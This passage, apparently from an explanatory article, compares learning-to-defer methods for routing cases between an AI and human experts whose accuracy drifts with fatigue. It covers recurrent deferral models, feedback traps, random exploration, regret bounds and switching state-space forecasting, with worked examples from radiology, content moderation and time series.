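The gains are in points over the comparison system. Feedback helped the recurrent version more during the dip than before it. But the version with one output per position, which gets no feedback, did better during the dip for two annotators and equally well for the third. One reason may be that the system can detect a short dip from feedback only when the dip is almost over. A 15-point drop over five images causes less than one extra error on average, and the system sees that error only if it deferred the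 image.

The recurrent version also did less well when sessions ran ten images longer than in training. When annotator 54's simulated accuracy on those extra images was ten points below its level at the end of the training sessions, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the system with no time information. The other version, which reused its last deferral output, stayed slightly ahead of that system in every such test. Following the expert's results can therefore make a system perform worse if the network has learned to rely on a pattern that no longer holds.

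### A simulated working week

The medical test used real images from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, but the radiologist was simulated. The weekly pattern came from Vosshenrich and colleagues' study of residents' reports, which did not measure accuracy directly.

Mou and colleagues therefore had to choose an accuracy scale. They first scaled the pattern to run from 69.5% to 88.5%, the range that three radiologists had shown across five types of finding. This probably exaggerates how much one person's accuracy changes over a week, since much of that range reflects differences between types of finding. Even so, they report that drift of this size was too small to change the deferral decisions. They then amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy varied between 50% (guessing) and 100%.

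With this amplified drift, the recurrent version raised the average AUC over 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836, and the version with one output per position raised it to 0.837. In a second simulation, based on residents in an emergency department, both versions raised the AUC from 0.774 to about 0.806. These systems had a separate model for each weekday, so the gains came from following changes within the day. When a single model covered the emergency department's whole week of 50 steps, the recurrent version raised the AUC from 0.770 to 0.795, less than the 0.804 reached by the version with one output per position.

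For three findings that the AI was poor at recognising, the AUC came close to 1 when the simulated radiologist was most accurate. Part of the gain came from sending these findings to someone who was hardly ever wrong at those times. The amplified curves, which the researchers call a "stress test", are useful for checking that a system can follow large changes. The result that the original drift was too small to matter may be more relevant to a hospital.

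The third test used 24,783 tweets, which the system had to classify as hate speech, offensive or neither. In three scenarios, the simulated moderators' accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, rose briefly and then fell, or improved with practice from 65%. The recurrent version raised accuracy by 1.35, 1.34 and 0.87 points respectively. The researchers chose all three curves so that they crossed the AI's own accuracy of about 88%, which gives a system that follows drift more opportunity to help.

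### The feedback trap

When a system stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no more results that could show the expert has recovered, so seeded cases can help. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their recurrent network is partly protected because it may start deferring again when its learned time pattern predicts a recovery, but it would miss a recovery at an unusual time.

A similar trap arises when a system is learning about the AI's accuracy rather than the expert's current state. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns how accurate the AI is from expert reviews. If the system overestimates the AI's accuracy, it stops asking for reviews and never corrects the estimate. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate. By its formula, if the system handles 10,000 queries and experts find 90 of the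 first 100 reviewed answers correct, it treats the AI as only about 70% accurate. After 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the estimate rises to 85%. The low estimate makes the system defer to experts while evidence is scarce. However, the algorithm assumes that experts are always right, so it can't adjust when an expert tires and becomes less accurate.

In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the system learns to correct an expert's predictable errors, such as forecasts that are always too high. Its early corrections are poor, which can make a useful expert look not worth consulting. The system therefore gives a bonus to experts whose value is still uncertain, so that it consults them long enough to learn how useful they are.

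A more direct way out of the trap is to defer some cases at random. The radiologist in the seeded-cases example is 81% accurate when tired and 95% when rested, while the AI is 85% accurate. Suppose the system needs 20 results to judge even roughly whether the radiologist has recovered.

| Share of cases deferred at random | Cases until 20 results arrive | Extra errors before the system notices a recovery | Extra errors per 1,000 cases while the expert is still tired |
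|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 198 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 400 | 38 | 2 |
| 20% | 100 | 8 | 8 |

In the hospital from the earlier examples, the AI decides 130 images per radiologist in each shift. At a rate of 5%, the system would need three shifts to detect that a radiologist had recovered, or longer if it had to wait for true diagnoses instead of using seeded cases.

### Learning from one choice at a time

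*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses random exploration with several experts whose accuracy and availability change. For each case, the system either picks a label itself or chooses an available expert, then learns only whether that choice was right.

At step $t$, the algorithm picks a random option with probability

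$$\gamma_t=\min\{1/2,\ t^{-1/3}\}$$

and otherwise picks the option that currently looks best. The probability of a random pick is 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth. To correct for how rarely it tries some options, the algorithm gives rare choices more weight. If an expert had a 5% chance of being chosen, the result counts 20 times. This makes the estimates right on average but also noisy.

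Dang and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which here is the system's expected total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Over $T$ cases, the regret is of order

$$(BN^{3/2}\rho+1)\,T^{2/3}$$

where $N$ is the number of labels plus experts, $B$ limits the size of the weights in the scoring rule and $\rho$ limits the size of the inputs. If the system handles 1,000 times as many cases, the bound on total regret grows 100-fold, so the bound on average regret per case shrinks to a tenth. In the long run, the system does about as well as the best fixed policy.

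The bound is of little use over short periods. With two labels and one expert, $N$ is 3. Dang and colleagues give 3 as a sufficient value of $B$ for their analysis. If $B$ is 3 and the constant hidden by "of order" is 1, the bound exceeds one error per case until the system has handled at least 4,600 cases, or about 35 shifts at 130 images a shift. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

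It also depends on assumptions that a tiring expert could easily break:

- **A linear rule is good enough.** The system scores each option with a weighted sum of the input's features, and a single set of weights has to achieve the lowest possible training loss on every case.
- **The future doesn't depend on the system's choices.** The experts' accuracy can change in any way over time, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before the system makes its random choices. If deferring a case tires the expert, this assumption fails.
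- **The standard of comparison is a fixed policy.** Suppose an expert switches unpredictably between 95% and 81% accuracy, spending half the time at each, while the AI is always 88% accurate. A fixed policy that can't detect the switches gets 88% right whether it always defers or never does. Someone who knew the expert's current state would get 91.5% right. A system could therefore have no regret and still gain nothing from following the drift.

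The last limitation is partly unavoidable. Dang and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero if the comparison policy can change freely at every step.

They also prove a faster rate, of order $\sqrt T$, for cases in which one option is far better than the others. But their condition compares the best option's score with the total for all options. The label probabilities already add up to one, so an accurate expert raises the total to nearly two, and no option can have much more than half of that. The condition therefore holds only if one label is almost certainly correct and every available expert is nearly useless, which is when a system has least reason to defer.

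In the main test, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert initially knew two categories and guessed on the others, and their specialities gradually changed. The system usually chose experts who were accurate on the articles it sent them. But the change was spread over 100,000 articles, and a radiologist who reads 120 images a shift would need more than 800 shifts to see that many. A further test used real people's labels from CIFAR-10H, with added errors and no drift. The system got 65% right, compared with 61% for one that deferred to a random expert when the AI was unsure.

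The decreasing exploration rate also works poorly for an expert whose accuracy keeps changing. With two labels and one expert, only a third of the random picks go to the expert. By the millionth case, the system would randomly refer only about one case in 300 to an expert it had stopped choosing. With a constant rate, the system would detect late recoveries sooner, but the random picks would keep causing extra errors for as long as it ran.

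### Inferring changes nobody has observed

A system can also escape the trap by estimating how the expert's state changes while it isn't consulting them. The two-state filter for annotators is a simple example. After two errors in a row, it puts the chance that an annotator is tired at 85%. Suppose the system then stops deferring, and that with each case a tired annotator has a 4% chance of recovering and an alert one has a 1% chance of tiring. The chance that the annotator is tired falls to 43% after 20 cases and 25% after 50. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right, the system would try the annotator again after 16 cases. This doesn't require random deferral, but the designer has to know how quickly people recover.

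Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, apply a richer version of this idea to forecasting. The system either issues its own forecast or pays to use an expert's. Behind the forecasts, the model assumes a hidden state $s_t$ that changes at each step:

$$s_t=A_{z_t}\,s_{t-1}+\text{noise}$$

The regime $z_t$ is also hidden and can switch, for example from ordinary demand to a sudden surge. It determines how the state changes (the matrix $A$) and how noisy that change is. All the experts share part of the state, and the rest is specific to each one.

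The system learns this model from an archive that contains every available expert's past forecasts and the outcomes. In use, it receives only the forecast of the expert it consults, but it can use that forecast to update its estimates for the others. Suppose the forecasts of experts A and B are equally uncertain and have a correlation of 0.8. If A's forecast is two units higher than the system predicted, the system raises its prediction of B's forecast by 1.6 units, and the variance of that prediction falls by 64%. The system also keeps updating its estimates for experts who are temporarily unavailable.

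Montreuil and colleagues prove that, without exploration, regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$ even against a comparison policy that changes its choice at every step. The result requires an accurate model and either an archive that helps distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones or outcomes that show how the experts' errors are changing. Outcomes are unlikely to show this for a radiologist, because a patient's diagnosis contains no information about how tired the radiologist is.

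The comparison policy also uses only the information available to the system. If that information includes no evidence that an expert has recovered, the policy can't respond to the recovery either, so missing it doesn't count as regret. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will escape the feedback trap.

The method was tested on three time series, from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, with four statistical forecasting programs as the experts. It had the lowest cost on all three, and on Jena its cost was 9.6% lower than the best of eight other methods achieved. In a simulation with known regimes, adding a model that could switch between them cut the cost by 43% when the regimes switched and made almost no difference when they didn't.

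In radiology, the true diagnosis of an image that the AI cleared may never be known, whereas a forecasting system gets the outcome whether or not it consulted an expert. A hospital would also need an archive of images that had each been read by several radiologists. The idea of a shared state could still be useful, because a busy night may affect everyone on duty, and one radiologist's errors would then be a reason to check the others.

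### The methods compared

| Method | What the system observes in use | Form of drift | Does deferring change the expert? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, one output per position | Position in the session | The same curve in every session | No | Simulated experts; replay of three annotators' answers |
| Mou and colleagues, recurrent | Results of deferred cases, in order | No set formula, but learned from past sessions | No | The same |
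| Dang and colleagues | Whether the chosen option was right | Any, if fixed in advance | No | Mostly simulated experts; one test with real labels but no drift |
| Montreuil and colleagues | Every outcome; the consulted expert's forecast | Switches between hidden regimes | No | Forecasting programs on three time series |
| FALCON | Number of cases the expert has read | Warm-up, then decline with workload | Yes | Simulated experts |

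Only FALCON allows for the effect of deferral on the expert, and it doesn't use the expert's results. A system that did both would face another problem, because the random deferrals used to check whether a tired radiologist has recovered also add to the workload. If the hospital randomly deferred 20% of the 130 images that the AI would otherwise decide, each radiologist would read 26 images on top of the usual 120, which could delay recovery.
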